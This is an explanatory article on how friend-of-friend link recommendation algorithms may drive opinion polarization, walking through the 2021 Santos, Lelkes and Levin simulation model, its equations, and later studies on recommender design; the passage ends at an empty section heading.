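# Fernando P. Santos on link recommendation algorithms and polarization in online networks

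## The 2021 paper and what it claims

Link recommendation algorithms suggest new people to befriend or follow on a social network. Facebook's "People You May Know" is one example, and X and LinkedIn have similar features. These algorithms influence who a user's contacts are, whereas feed algorithms choose which of those contacts' posts appear first.

In December 2021, Fernando P. Santos, Yphtach Lelkes and Simon Levin published *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, a simulation study of how link recommendations might affect political opinions over time. They argue that recommending links between people who already share many contacts can push a population towards polarization, meaning a wide spread of opinions, even if neither the users nor the algorithm chooses links based on people's views.

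### Why platforms suggest friends of friends

A platform has to choose from millions of strangers the few a given user might plausibly accept. Shared contacts are a convenient clue, because the platform already has a record of who knows whom and can count common friends without guessing at anyone's interests. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Santos's group, notes that methods for predicting new ties have long used this simple count with great success.

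Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (2024) describes how Facebook suggests friends in practice. The system first gathers candidates, who may include friends of the user's friends and members of the same groups. It then scores each candidate by how likely the user is to respond, and finally filters out profiles that may break Facebook's rules. Shared contacts affect both the gathering and the scoring. Any friend of a friend has at least one contact in common with the user, and the scoring signals Meta lists include the ratio of mutual friends to total friends. Meta also lists many other signals, such as how many friend requests the candidate has pending and how recently the candidate was active. A Facebook spokesperson told the technology site Gizmodo that the suggestions use more than 100 signals, while the company's help page at the time gave mutual friends as the most common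 reason for a suggestion.

The premise of the 2021 paper simplifies a real practice. Shared contacts matter a good deal on Facebook, but they are never the only factor, and nobody outside the company can say exactly how much they matter.

### The basic terms in a small network

Suppose Ana is friends with Ben, Carla and Dan, and the platform is choosing one of three people to suggest to her as a new friend. Eva is also friends with Ben, Carla and Dan. Farid is friends with Dan, and his other friends know nobody in this circle. Grace has no friends in common with Ana.

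A town is arguing about whether to ban cars from its centre. Each person's opinion is a number, which is positive if they favour the ban, negative if they oppose it and zero if they are neutral. Ana's is +2.

| Candidate | Contacts shared with Ana | Opinion | Distance from Ana's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Farid | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Grace | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Structural similarity is how alike two users are based only on the network, measured here by the number of contacts they share. By that measure, Eva is the best match for Ana. Opinion similarity is how close two users' opinions are, which makes Grace the best match for Ana and Eva the worst.

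Each measure corresponds to a habit that sociologists observed long before social media. Triadic closure is the tendency of two people with a common contact to become connected, as when Ben has Ana and Eva to dinner and they become friends. Homophily is the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, as when Ana and Grace meet at a rally for the ban. A recommender imitates triadic closure when it counts shared contacts, and homophily when it matches opinions or interests. According to Dantas Franco and colleagues, Meta, X and LinkedIn commonly mention both shared connections and common interests when they explain their systems publicly.

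The contrast between the two measures in the table is deliberate. In real life they often agree, because friends influence one another and people pick friends who resemble them, so two people with the same friends often hold the same views. Dantas Franco and colleagues point out that peer influence, homophily and triadic closure all produce dense groups of like-minded people, which makes it hard to tell from data which of them was responsible. A simulation is useful here because it can switch one of them off.

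### The question and the claims

Santos, Lelkes and Levin begin with the observation that supporters of opposing political parties increasingly dislike and avoid each other. Offline, people mostly decide for themselves whom to meet, but online an algorithm often suggests connections, and the paper examines how these suggestions affect polarization in the long term. The answer was unclear partly because contact with the other side may bring people's views together or drive them further apart. The claims below concern the distance between opinions, which is different from dislike of opponents.

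Other researchers had already built models in which a population polarizes because people replace contacts who disagree with them with contacts who agree. Replacing one tie with another is called rewiring. Santos, Lelkes and Levin also used rewiring, but in their model it depends on shared neighbours instead of agreement, with new ties going preferentially to people who have many neighbours in common in the network.

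**Recommending structurally similar people produces closed communities.** The small network shows how this can happen. Ana accepts the platform's suggestion to befriend Eva. Ben, Carla and Dan do not know each other yet, but they all share Ana and Eva as contacts, so the platform suggests them to each other next. Once Ben befriends Carla and Dan, those two have a third shared contact, which strengthens the case for linking them. Each accepted suggestion thus makes another one inside the group more likely. But people can keep up with only so many friends, and Dan drops Farid to make room. Farid now shares no contacts with anyone in the circle, so a recommender that relies on shared contacts is very unlikely to suggest him again.

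**Closed communities let opposed opinions persist even when no one avoids disagreement.** Ana and Eva began with different opinions, but if the five people in their circle now talk mostly to one another, they may well settle on a common view. Another circle across town may settle on the opposite view, and with few ties between the two circles, nothing brings their views back together. Santos and his co-authors call the result "inadvertent echo chambers", where an echo chamber is a closely tied group whose members mostly meet opinions like their own. The claim assumes that people influence their contacts and that contact inside a group brings views together, so it depends on a rule for how people change their minds as well as on the recommender.

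**In simulations where some people converge with opponents and others recoil from them, connecting structurally dissimilar people moderates opinions.** This is the least obvious of the claims, because people who recoil become more extreme with each opponent they meet. The claim is about populations that contain both kinds of people, and some individuals may still harden on contact. Moderation also differs from agreement. If everyone in a town held the same extreme view, there would be no polarization, but radicalization, the average distance of opinions from neutral, would be high.

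Structurally dissimilar people, who share few or no contacts, may still agree. Grace shares no contacts with Ana but agrees with her completely, while Eva shares the most contacts with Ana and agrees with her least. An algorithm that introduced Ana to Grace would follow the third claim without exposing Ana to any disagreement. Recommending distant people exposes users to different opinions only where people in the network are already sorted by opinion, so that those who are far apart in it also tend to disagree. Santos and his coauthors argue that recommending people by shared contacts creates this situation.

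### The authors and the special feature

Santos trained as a computer scientist at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, where he completed his doctorate in 2018. He was then a postdoctoral fellow with Levin at Princeton, and is now an associate professor at the University of Amsterdam's Informatics Institute. Levin is an ecologist and evolutionary biologist at Princeton who also works on complex systems outside biology. Lelkes is a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania.

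The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), in a special feature called "The Dynamics of Political Polarization". According to Princeton University's *Political polarization and its echo chambers*, fifteen teams of political scientists and complex-systems theorists worked on the project behind the feature, and they treated polarization as the product of many people influencing one another over time. Levin, who co-wrote the paper, also edited the feature with the political scientist Helen Milner and the economist Charles Perrings.

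In a related paper, Christopher Tokita, Andy Guess and Corina Tarnita modelled users who unfollow accounts they consider untrustworthy sources of news. They found that this can also sort a network by politics, even if the users do not know each other's party. They attribute the damage to the ties that people cut, while Santos, Lelkes and Levin attribute it to the ties that an algorithm proposes. Neither paper assumes that people set out to avoid the other side.

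### How others described it

Crossref, which tracks references between scholarly works, had counted 168 citations of the paper by June 2026. Some later work builds on it directly. For example, Dantas Franco and colleagues use its measure of radicalization and treat the paper as one end of a scale, the case where a recommender uses only the network and ignores opinions.

Princeton's public summary got the central point wrong. It reports that people who "preferentially connect to people with similar opinions" create an echo chamber which polarizes everyone in the network. That is the older explanation, which Santos and his coauthors expressly distinguish from their own. In the example above, the paper's mechanism connects Ana with Eva, who disagrees with her about the cars, whereas Princeton's wording would have her connect with Grace.

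The slip matters because the two explanations have different remedies. If polarization comes from matching people by opinion, a platform can defend itself by showing that it neither collects nor uses political data. If shared contacts are enough, that defence fails, because a recommender with no information about anyone's politics could still help split its users into camps. Princeton's summary also describes people in a network with a variety of viewpoints as tending to moderate one another. This is closer to the paper, but it again attributes to opinions what the paper attributes to the shape of the network, and it leaves out the people who recoil from opposing views.

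Princeton also quotes Levin, who called the phenomenon relatively new and said it "has likely sped and reinforced the segmentation of our societies". This is a judgement about real societies. The simulations can show that the mechanism is possible, but data from real platforms are needed to determine whether it has had much effect.

### Santos on its importance and limits

Santos gave his own account in the *IAS Review*, a publication of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study. As the paper does, he emphasizes that recommenders that suggest people with many friends in common lead to tight-knit communities, and that isolated communities can sustain diverging opinions. He adds that suggesting such people is "likely to be the case in current applications", an assumption about industry practice that Meta's description partly supports.

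He gives three reasons why the work matters. It helps explain how network algorithms affect polarization and consensus. It suggests that small changes in how a platform makes recommendations can have large effects on the flow of information and on opinion. It also supports studying people and algorithms as one system in which each keeps adapting to the other. The second reason has the most practical interest because it implies that a platform could reduce polarization by adjusting a recommender it already runs.

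Santos names the reliance on common friends as the limitation. He invites other researchers to study, in theory and with data, how more complex recommendations might produce ties that users find useful and are likely to accept, while also curbing polarization. These aims can conflict. Random recommendations would avoid the closed communities, but few people would accept them, and a platform would have little reason to make them.

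### RE-LINK

In September 2023 the European Research Council awarded Santos a five-year Starting Grant of about 1.5 million euros to study this trade-off in a larger project, RE-LINK ("Responsible Link-Recommendations in Dynamic Environments"). According to the University of Amsterdam's *ERC Starting Grant for eight UvA and Amsterdam UMC researchers* (2023), his team will first model how link recommendations influence social behaviour, then develop algorithms that benefit society in the long term while keeping their short-term performance.

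In the project's entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, Santos proposes simulations in which people's behaviour evolves on a network that grows by the rules of thumb that recommenders use. He plans to analyse them with evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread in a population as people copy what succeeds. The new recommenders are meant to encourage cooperation, collective action and the control of misinformation, and he plans to test them in large simulations, in online experiments and on real-world data. That list of targets does not include polarization, although the university's announcement mentions it first among the things that algorithms affect. In Instituto Superior Técnico's *Project developed by Técnico alumnus receives European funding of 1.5 million euros*, Santos says he also aims to reduce discrimination between people from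 different social groups.

RE-LINK funded the 2026 study by Dantas Franco and colleagues, which returns to polarization and uses a single recommender based on both shared contacts and similar opinions.

Santos's public statements about real platforms vary in confidence. In the grant proposal, he refers to "the evidence" that social media worsen radicalization and misinformation and incite hate, and says there is an urgent need to understand their algorithms. A year after winning the grant, he was more careful about link recommendation in particular. In the abstract of a September 2024 talk, *The impacts of link recommendation algorithms on human social dynamics*, he wrote that these algorithms influence how networks evolve, but that their long-term effects on human social dynamics "remain unclear".

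## How the model works and what it shows

The simulations follow a fixed population of users, each with contacts and an opinion on a single topic. At every time step, each user in turn gains one contact and drops another. All users then revise their opinions under the influence of their current contacts.

The notation of Dantas Franco and colleagues (2026) presents the rules most clearly. Their recommender follows the 2021 rewiring rule when it gives opinions no weight. Their opinion rule is a step-by-step version of the one Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues proposed in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks* (2019). Santos cites the same work when describing the 2021 model in his article for the University of Amsterdam.

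### Gaining and losing a tie

On a user's turn, the recommender gives a weight to everyone who is not yet that user's contact:

weight = (c(1 − 2ε) + ε)^η

Here c is the number of contacts the two people share. The noise term ε (epsilon) is a small positive number that gives people with no shared contacts some chance of being suggested. The exponent η (eta) sets how strongly the recommender favours candidates with more shared contacts. A candidate's chance of selection is their weight divided by the total weight of all candidates.

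If three candidates share 4, 2 and 0 contacts with the user and ε is 0.01, their weights are 3.93, 1.97 and 0.01 before the exponent is applied.

| η | 4 shared contacts | 2 shared contacts | 0 shared contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| 1 | 66% | 33% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | about 1 in 70 million |

At η = 0, suggestions are random. At η = 1, a candidate with twice as many shared contacts is about twice as likely to be suggested, and above 1, more than twice as likely.

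Most users have many more strangers around them than the one in this table. With 80 strangers, the chance that the new tie goes to one of them is about 12% at η = 1, about 1 in 2,400 at η = 2 and about 1 in 850,000 at η = 3. A proportional recommender therefore keeps creating a few ties to distant parts of the network, while a somewhat steeper one creates almost none.

The user always accepts the suggestion and then drops one of their earlier contacts at random, which keeps the total number of ties constant. Suppose everyone has ten contacts. Each of the two people in a tie has a one-in-ten chance of dropping it on their turn, so the tie has about an 81% chance of surviving one time step and about a 12% chance of surviving ten. Inside a dense group, the recommender soon restores most of the dropped ties, because two former contacts still have others in common. But at high η it almost never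 restores a tie between two separate groups, just as it stopped suggesting Farid to Ana's circle.

### Changing opinions

Once everyone has had a turn, all opinions change at the same moment:

x(t+1) = γx(t) + K × (average of tanh(αx) over the user's contacts)

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value in the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| x(t) | a person's opinion at time step t, with zero as neutral | – |
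| γ (gamma) | the share of an opinion that lasts to the next time step | 0.99 |
| K | the strength of social influence | 0.1 |
| α (alpha) | how quickly a contact's influence grows with their conviction | 0.3 |

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns a contact's opinion into a push between −1 and +1. It rises almost linearly near zero and then levels off, so extreme people have only limited extra influence. With α = 0.3, a contact at +5 pushes with force 0.91 and a contact at +10 with force 0.995. Baumann and colleagues interpret α as how controversial the topic is, because at high values even people with mild views push hard.

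A person at +2 whose contacts are all at +2 moves to 2.03. The same person moves to 1.95 if the contacts are all at −1, and to 1.98 with no influence at all. Agreement therefore makes people more extreme as well as bringing them together, until the 1% of their opinion that fades at each time step cancels the push from their contacts. For a group in full agreement, that happens at about 9.95, just under the maximum of K/(1 − γ) = 10.

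Whether opinions grow depends on α. Near zero, tanh(αx) is almost equal to αx, so if everyone holds the same small opinion x, their next opinion is about (γ + Kα)x. It grows if γ + Kα is above 1, which requires α to exceed (1 − γ)/K = 0.1. At α = 0.3, a small shared opinion grows by 2% per time step.

Below 0.1, the most extreme person in the population must move closer to neutral at every time step, whoever their contacts are, so no recommender could produce lasting camps. In this model, an algorithm can divide people only over a topic that already provokes strong enough feelings in them.

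### Why closed groups matter

The following calculation is an illustration and appears in neither paper. Take two camps of equal size, one where everyone's opinion is +x and one where everyone's is −x. A share q of each person's ties cross to the other camp. For someone in the first camp, the share 1 − q of contacts push towards +x and the share q push the other way, so the average push is (1 − 2q)tanh(αx). Opinions stay where they are if this push exactly replaces what fades:

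(1 − γ)x = K(1 − 2q)tanh(αx)

The equation has a solution with two opposed camps only if Kα(1 − 2q) exceeds 1 − γ, because tanh(αx) is always smaller than αx for positive x. With the usual values, 0.03(1 − 2q) must exceed 0.01, so q must be below one third.

That condition is not enough, because the balance must also survive small disturbances. Suppose some piece of news moves everyone in both camps by the same small amount d towards the positive side. Since all of a person's contacts have moved equally, it makes no difference how many of them are in the other camp. One time step later the shift is

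d × (γ + Kα(1 − tanh²(αx)))

The shift dies out only if Kα(1 − tanh²(αx)) is smaller than 1 − γ. With the usual values, tanh(αx) must be above 0.816, which puts the camps further than 3.82 from neutral. Inserting that opinion into the balance equation gives q = 0.266. **The two camps can stay opposed only if fewer than about 27% of each person's ties cross over.**

Ties between the two camps make both camps' opinions milder, and mild camps are easily pulled to the other side. If everyone has ten contacts and two of them are in the other camp, the camps can stay at opinions of about +5.6 and −5.6. If three are in the other camp, the slightest imbalance eventually moves the whole population to one extreme. The recommender can therefore keep two groups apart without cutting every tie between them, as long as it makes those ties fairly scarce.

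Dantas Franco and colleagues say that, with these values, any connected network reaches one-sided agreement if its ties are fixed or change at random. The illustration is a counterexample for fixed ties. Its two camps are connected, with 10% of their ties crossing between them, yet they can stay at about +7.9 and −7.9 indefinitely.

Fontan and Altafini (2017) support the same qualification with a more general proof in *Multiequilibria analysis for a class of collective decision-making networked systems*. It covers fixed, connected networks in which influence levels off as it does here. They prove that balanced states with people on both sides of neutral exist once social influence passes a threshold, which is lower when the network is easier to divide into weakly linked parts. Applied to the two camps, their condition gives the same limit of one third. In their numerical tests, some of these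 states are stable and others are not.

Dantas Franco and colleagues infer from their remark that any polarization in their runs comes solely from the changing ties. That is reasonable if a run starts from a well-mixed network. But if the network already has strong communities, fixed ties could sustain a split by themselves, and the recommender would only have to preserve the communities.

The importance of scarce ties does not depend on this particular opinion rule. *Majority Model on a network with communities*, by Lambiotte, Ausloos and Hołyst, uses a much simpler one, in which three people at a time adopt whatever opinion most of them hold. Some people belong to both of the model's two communities. A split, with the communities holding opposed opinions, is mathematically possible while fewer than about 47% of each community's members belong to both, but it is stable only below about 36%.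 These are percentages of people, so they can't be compared with the 27%, which is a percentage of ties. Both models, though, have a range in which a split can exist but cannot last. In finite populations, chance eventually turns even a stable split into agreement, but this takes longer in larger populations.

### Three outcomes

In the 2021 simulations, the outcome depends on both α and η. A student's course summary, University of Toronto Scarborough's *Modeling algorithms such as "people you may know"*, describes three kinds of result in the paper's figures:

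- **Neutral agreement:** when α is low, everyone loses interest and opinions fade to zero.
- **One-sided extremity:** when α is higher but shared contacts count for little, the whole population moves to the same side. Radicalization is high, but there is almost no polarization.
- **Two opposed camps:** when α is higher and the recommender strongly favours shared contacts, the population splits, and both radicalization and polarization are high.

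Baumann and colleagues had found the same three outcomes, but in their model the split required homophily, the tendency to contact people with similar opinions. When people chose contacts at random, everyone ended up on one side. Their model also redraws all contacts at every time step, so nobody keeps a contact long enough to introduce them to anyone. The 2021 mechanism relies on shared contacts and therefore needs ties that last for some time.

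With the 2026 values, the calculation above puts the boundary of the neutral region at α = 0.1. Dantas Franco and colleagues found a threshold for η in simulations, averaging 50 independent runs at each setting. When the recommender relies mainly on shared contacts, polarization appears only when η is above 1. This fits the calculation about the 80 strangers, because at η = 1 enough random ties remain to keep mixing the population.

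In the model's runs, a recommender that relies strongly on shared contacts tends to produce one large, closely tied majority and many small communities that oppose it, rather than two unified camps. The network breaks into the most separate parts when opinions have no weight in the recommendations.

Measured polarization is lower when the camps are unequal in size, even if no one is more moderate. If half the population is at +9.95 and half at −9.95, the standard deviation is 9.95. If the split is 90 to 10, it falls to about 6. Dantas Franco and colleagues derive the general relationship in their supplement, where they write that radicalization is twice polarization when two internally uniform camps are equal in size. Their own formulas, however, give radicalization and polarization the same value in that case.

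Closed groups do not always disagree. If two groups have no ties to each other and begin with no overall leaning, each settles on one side independently, and half the time they settle on the same one. When that happens, the network is fragmented and everyone holds an extreme view, but polarization is zero. The recommender creates conditions in which opposed views can last, but chance or earlier differences determine whether the groups oppose each other.

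### Users who recoil from opponents

In the model described so far, users with opposing opinions always pull each other closer. Santos, Lelkes and Levin modelled mixed populations, in which some users instead move away from opposing opinions, and found that connecting structurally dissimilar users moderated opinions. A negative η in the weight formula would favour such connections. At η = −1, the candidate in the earlier table with no shared contacts would have a 99% chance of selection.

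A second illustration, which uses a simpler rule than a full simulation would need, suggests one reason ties to opponents can help such a population. It assumes that opponents push a recoiling user away exactly as hard as equally convinced allies pull that user along. It also assumes that 30% of each camp recoils and that a quarter of all ties cross between camps. Ordinary users settle about 4.6 from neutral, and recoiling users about 9.1. The average distance is 5.9, compared with 9.95 if the camps had no ties between them.

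Meeting opponents does little to make the recoiling users more extreme, because agreement with their own side would have made them extreme anyway. Ordinary users become much milder when they meet opponents, so the recoiling users' allies push them less hard toward the extreme, and even the recoiling users end up slightly less extreme than if they had met only their own side.

The benefit depends on who is in the population, since ties across the divide would moderate nobody if everyone recoiled under this rule. It also depends on the ceiling on influence. If hostile contact could push people past the point where agreement leaves them, more such contact might do net harm. Dantas Franco and colleagues left recoiling users out of their 2026 model and suggest adding them to test its results.

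### How much depends on the assumptions

The model covers only one topic, so it leaves out the cohesion that can come from agreement on other issues. Two people who disagree about cars may agree about schools, and a tie between them can then connect allies as well as opponents. In the same special feature, Mari Kawakatsu, Corina Tarnita, Levin and Lelkes modelled people with several interests. According to Princeton University, they found that society holds together better when people care about a wider range of issues, although extreme partisanship weakens this effect.

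Dantas Franco and colleagues justify the fading of opinions by describing a "hot topic" that matters only while others discuss it. At γ = 0.99, the strength of a person's opinion halves in about 69 time steps if they have no contacts. Such fading fits a passing controversy better than party loyalty, yet the 2021 paper begins with the problem of hostility between parties.

The model assumes that users accept every suggested tie. If they rejected suggestions at random, ties would simply change more slowly. If they rejected people they disagreed with, their choices would reintroduce homophily and the camps would probably form more easily. The model also omits ties that begin outside the platform, such as at work or school, and a few of those could matter a great deal. In their supplement, Dantas Franco and colleagues varied the noise with both similarity strengths set to 2. The results barely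 changed between ε = 0.0001 and 0.01, but at 0.1 polarization behaved quite differently. In the example with 80 strangers, increasing ε from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the chance of a distant tie from 0.04% to about 5%.

The model drops ties at random, but people may be selective. They may be most loyal to contacts within their own circle, which would help to close it, or they may keep an old school friend who links them to another circle. Selective dropping can also divide a network by itself, as in Tokita, Guess and Tarnita's model of unfollowing. According to Princeton University, users in that model stay in politically mixed surroundings when they react less to the news and become isolated when they react constantly.

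Many people hardly ever remove a contact, and their ties to the other camp would then become a smaller share of their contacts instead of disappearing. Someone with ten contacts, five of them in the other camp, would need to add nine from their own camp to bring that share below 27%. Stable opposed camps could still form, but the network would never break into separate parts. Fragmentation depends much more on dropped ties than polarization does.

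**The population is fixed and small.** Nobody joins or leaves. Populations of 100 and 300 produce similar patterns in the supplement to the 2026 study, but both are far smaller than a real platform, and the formula can't be scaled up unchanged. With a million strangers, ε = 0.01 and η = 1, the strangers' combined weight would be 10,000, against 5.9 for the two candidates with shared contacts, so almost every suggestion would be random. At η = 3, the strangers' combined chance would be only about 1.4%. The value of η at which camps appear may therefore rise with the size of the network unless ε becomes smaller, so a threshold slightly above 1 doesn't show at what setting a real recommender would become divisive.

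Every user replaces a contact at every time step, while opinions shift by a few percent at most unless they are already close to neutral. Baumann and colleagues justify a similar difference in speed by arguing that people change their minds slowly about controversial matters. The difference matters because groups have to close before their members' views merge with everyone else's. If ties changed much more slowly, a population that began well mixed could reach one-sided agreement first, leaving no disagreement for the recommender to preserve.

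## What other simulations find and suggest for design

Whether a recommender polarizes a simulated population can depend on how the simulated people change their opinions. According to the literature review in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, Mäs and Bischofberger concluded this about personalization in general. Other researchers have tried friend-of-friend suggestions with opinion rules very different from the one Santos, Lelkes and Levin used.

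### Starting from a sorted network

*The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2021) simulated 400 users with about 5,500 one-way ties, like follows on X. A user who accepts a suggestion drops an old contact at random, as in Santos's 2021 model.

Each simulation was run under two opinion rules. In the bounded confidence model, opinions lie between 0 and 1. A user who meets someone less than 0.2 away moves a fifth of the way towards them, and ignores anyone further off. Under the other rule, users act like doctors working out whether a new drug is better than an old one. Those who think it is keep testing it, and users revise their beliefs when they see their contacts' results.

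Of the four recommenders Cinus and colleagues tested, the Jaccard index is closest to the 2021 rule, since it compares the contacts two users share with all the contacts either has. Personalized PageRank and SALSA follow chains of ties from the user and can reach more distant people. The fourth recommender matches users by opinion. Cinus and colleagues also varied how often users in the starting network shared their community's opinion (initial homophily) and how few ties ran between communities (separation). They ran 500 simulations for each recommender and compared them with runs without a recommender.

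The results for PageRank at the four extremes were as follows, with the range covering both opinion rules.

| Initial homophily | Separation | Change in echo chambers | Change in division between sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.04 to −0.03 | +0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | −0.04 to −0.02 | +0.02 to +0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | +0.02 to +0.08 | +0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | −0.01 to 0 | +0.02 to +0.03 |

The echo chamber measure is the correlation between users' opinions and the average opinion of their contacts. All four recommenders raised it when initial homophily was above 0.5 and separation below 0.3. They had little effect on it in networks with low homophily, and almost none where echo chambers already existed.

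The last column shows how rarely a random walk along the ties crosses from one side of the debate to the other. PageRank increased this division just as much at low homophily as at high, so only echo chambers need a sorted network. The Jaccard index slightly reduced the division in most networks and increased it only in those that were already polarized. This fits poorly with the 2021 argument, because the Jaccard index is the recommender most like a count of shared contacts, yet it divided people least.

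However, Cinus and colleagues limited the test to about 2,200 suggestions, or between five and six per user, because more would have broken the network into separate parts. In the 2026 simulations by Dantas Franco and colleagues, each user replaced a contact at least 1,200 times. Cinus and colleagues therefore measured only the early effect of a recommender, before closed groups could form. In their comparison runs, users never changed contacts, so the differences include both the effect of replacing ties and the effect of the rule for choosing new ones.

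Users' own choices had a far larger effect than the recommender's. Under bounded confidence, in the sorted but loosely separated network, the echo chamber measure rose by 0.76 when users tended to drop the contacts they disagreed with most, compared with 0.08 when they did not.

More elaborate recommenders may still behave like ones that count shared contacts. In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Espin-Noboa and colleagues (2022) repeatedly applied five algorithms to synthetic networks and found that all five tended to close triangles, which means linking nodes that already share a contact.

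### Many small groups

Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, ran their simulation until opinions stopped changing. Their 100 agents each hold one of two opinions, split evenly at the start. At every step, one agent either copies a random contact's opinion or moves one of its ties to an agent who shares its opinion. That agent can be anywhere in the network under network-wide rewiring, but must be a contact of a contact under friend-of-friend rewiring.

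They repeated each setting 500 times on three kinds of network: random networks, clustered networks in which neighbours tend to know each other, and networks with a few highly connected hubs. Frequent network-wide rewiring produced two echo chambers of nearly equal size. Friend-of-friend rewiring broke the network into many small echo chambers and left many agents with no contacts. In the clustered networks, the most common echo chamber size was only about eight members.

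The rule partly causes the isolation of these agents. An agent who has lost their last contact is nobody's friend of a friend, so no later suggestion can reach them. The noise term in the 2021 model prevents agents from getting stuck this way.

Friend-of-friend rewiring also left the two opinions more evenly balanced than network-wide rewiring, under which one opinion more often prevailed. Veider and colleagues measure the imbalance as magnetization, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for full agreement. In their results, friend-of-friend rewiring lowers magnetization. They state the opposite in their conclusion, which must be a mistake, since they treat lower magnetization as more polarized.

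These results don't isolate the 2021 mechanism, because both rewiring rules select by opinion. An extra test, in which half of the new ties go to people who disagree, comes closest. Friend-of-friend rewiring still produced more echo chambers than network-wide rewiring in that test, though it mostly produced isolated agents. Even this test doesn't ignore opinions, because in a circle where nearly everyone agrees, a recommender would have to search for people who disagree to make up half of the new ties.

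### Mixing shared contacts with opinions

Dantas Franco and colleagues built a recommender that can use either kind of similarity or both:

chance of suggestion = ρ × (chance by opinion) + (1 − ρ) × (chance by shared contacts)

The weight ρ (rho) runs from 0, which gives the 2021 rule, to 1, where only opinions count. The opinion part gives each candidate the weight (d(1 − 2ε) + ε)^−β, where d is the distance between the two opinions and β (beta) sets how strongly the recommender favours candidates with similar opinions.

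With ε = 0.01 and both exponents at 1, Ana's three candidates from the car-ban example have these chances:

| Candidate | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva: 3 shared contacts, opinion 3 away | 75% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Farid: 1 shared contact, opinion 1 away | 25% | 13% | 1% |
| Grace: no shared contacts, same opinion | 0.3% | 49% | 99% |

The mixture picks one of two recommenders at random, with no preference for a compromise candidate. Farid, who does tolerably on both measures, is therefore the least likely choice at ρ = 0.5.

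Dantas Franco and colleagues first gave both exponents the same value. At high values, every mixture produced polarization. Opinion-led suggestions (ρ above 0.5) usually produced two camps of similar size with no ties between them, and the highest polarization. Structure-led suggestions produced the large majority and scattered opposing groups described earlier, and the network broke up only at higher exponents. The exponents are not on a common scale, so this difference does not establish that shared contacts are a safer basis for suggestions. In the table, an exponent of 1 gives the best match 99% of the suggestions by opinion but only 75% of those by shared contacts.

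The result most relevant to design comes from networks with strong opinion matching (β = 4) and weak use of shared contacts. With ρ below 0.5, the whole population moved to one side. Radicalization was lowest between 0.5 and 0.75, where two groups of similar size held milder opposing opinions and stayed connected. Above 0.75, the groups drew apart and their opinions hardened. The lowest radicalization appeared when η, the exponent on shared contacts, was below 0.4.

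With an exponent that low, shared contacts barely affect the suggestions. In the earlier example with 80 strangers, when η = 0.4, about 81% of the structural suggestions are people who share no contacts with the user. These nearly random introductions seem to produce the moderating effect.

A rough calculation, which is not in the study, supports this reading. It assumes two equal camps, with a share ρ of suggestions based on opinion and always staying inside a camp, and the rest random. Half of the random suggestions cross between camps, so (1 − ρ)/2 of ties do. Given the earlier limit of about 27%, the camps can stay opposed only if ρ is above about 0.47. They settle about 4.3 from neutral at ρ = 0.5, 7.3 at ρ = 0.75 and 9.95 at ρ = 1. Below 0.47, everyone ends up at the same extreme. These results are close to what the simulations show.

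The 2021 warning about strong reliance on shared contacts still holds, but the later study adds that weak reliance can help where a platform already sorts people by opinion, because it lets some ties form between opposing sides. However, in the supplement, Dantas Franco and colleagues report that with β = 4 and ρ above 0.65, radicalization reaches its minimum only if η is negative. The recommender then prefers people with few shared contacts, whom users are least likely to want suggested. Another minimum appears at ρ = 0.25 with η near 2, but there the network has already broken apart.

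The choice of target matters too. A platform that minimized polarization alone would prefer one-sided extremity to two moderate groups that disagree.

### Does triadic closure mix groups or separate them?

Two earlier studies seem to contradict each other on the effect of triadic closure. Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018), in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, found that it amplifies homophily. Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, found that it reduces segregation. Both studies modeled groups with fixed membership, so neither accounts for persuasion.

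A simple calculation resolves most of the conflict. If two groups are the same size and 80% of everyone's ties are inside their own group, a friend of a friend belongs to your group with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Because 68% is less than 80%, introducing friends of friends mixes the network, though random introductions would mix it faster, since only 50% of them would be within a group. Abebe and colleagues proved both points for a standard model of random networks with groups.

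Asikainen and colleagues add a preference for one's own group when people decide whether to accept a new tie. If people are twice as likely to accept a candidate from their own group, 81% of new ties made through friends stay inside the group, compared with 67% of those made at random. The network becomes slightly more segregated, which makes the next set of friends of friends even more uniform. Abebe and colleagues object that this builds homophily into triadic closure itself. The objection is fair in theory, but a platform has to work with the preferences its users have.

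The same arithmetic helps explain why recommending people by shared contacts can mix the groups at one value of η and separate them at another. A proportional recommender (η = 1) comes close to Abebe and colleagues' assumption that every open triangle is equally likely to close. In the example, strangers from your own group share on average about 2.1 times as many contacts with you as strangers from the other group do. Raising that ratio to the power of η gives your own group 68% of suggestions at η = 1, 82% at η = 2 and 91% at η = 3.

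The outcome also depends on where the network starts. If only 60% of ties stay inside groups, just 56% of suggestions come from a user's own group even at η = 3, so the network still mixes. Cinus and colleagues similarly found a need for initial homophily. These figures are averages, however. In a small network, chance gives some pairs many more shared contacts than others, and a steep recommender can build new groups around them.

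Dantas Franco and colleagues made a similar comparison by removing the acceptance bias from Asikainen and colleagues' equations and adding an exponent to the triadic closure term. Ties between groups disappeared whenever the exponent exceeded 1, regardless of the weight given to opinion.

### Suggesting people outside the circle

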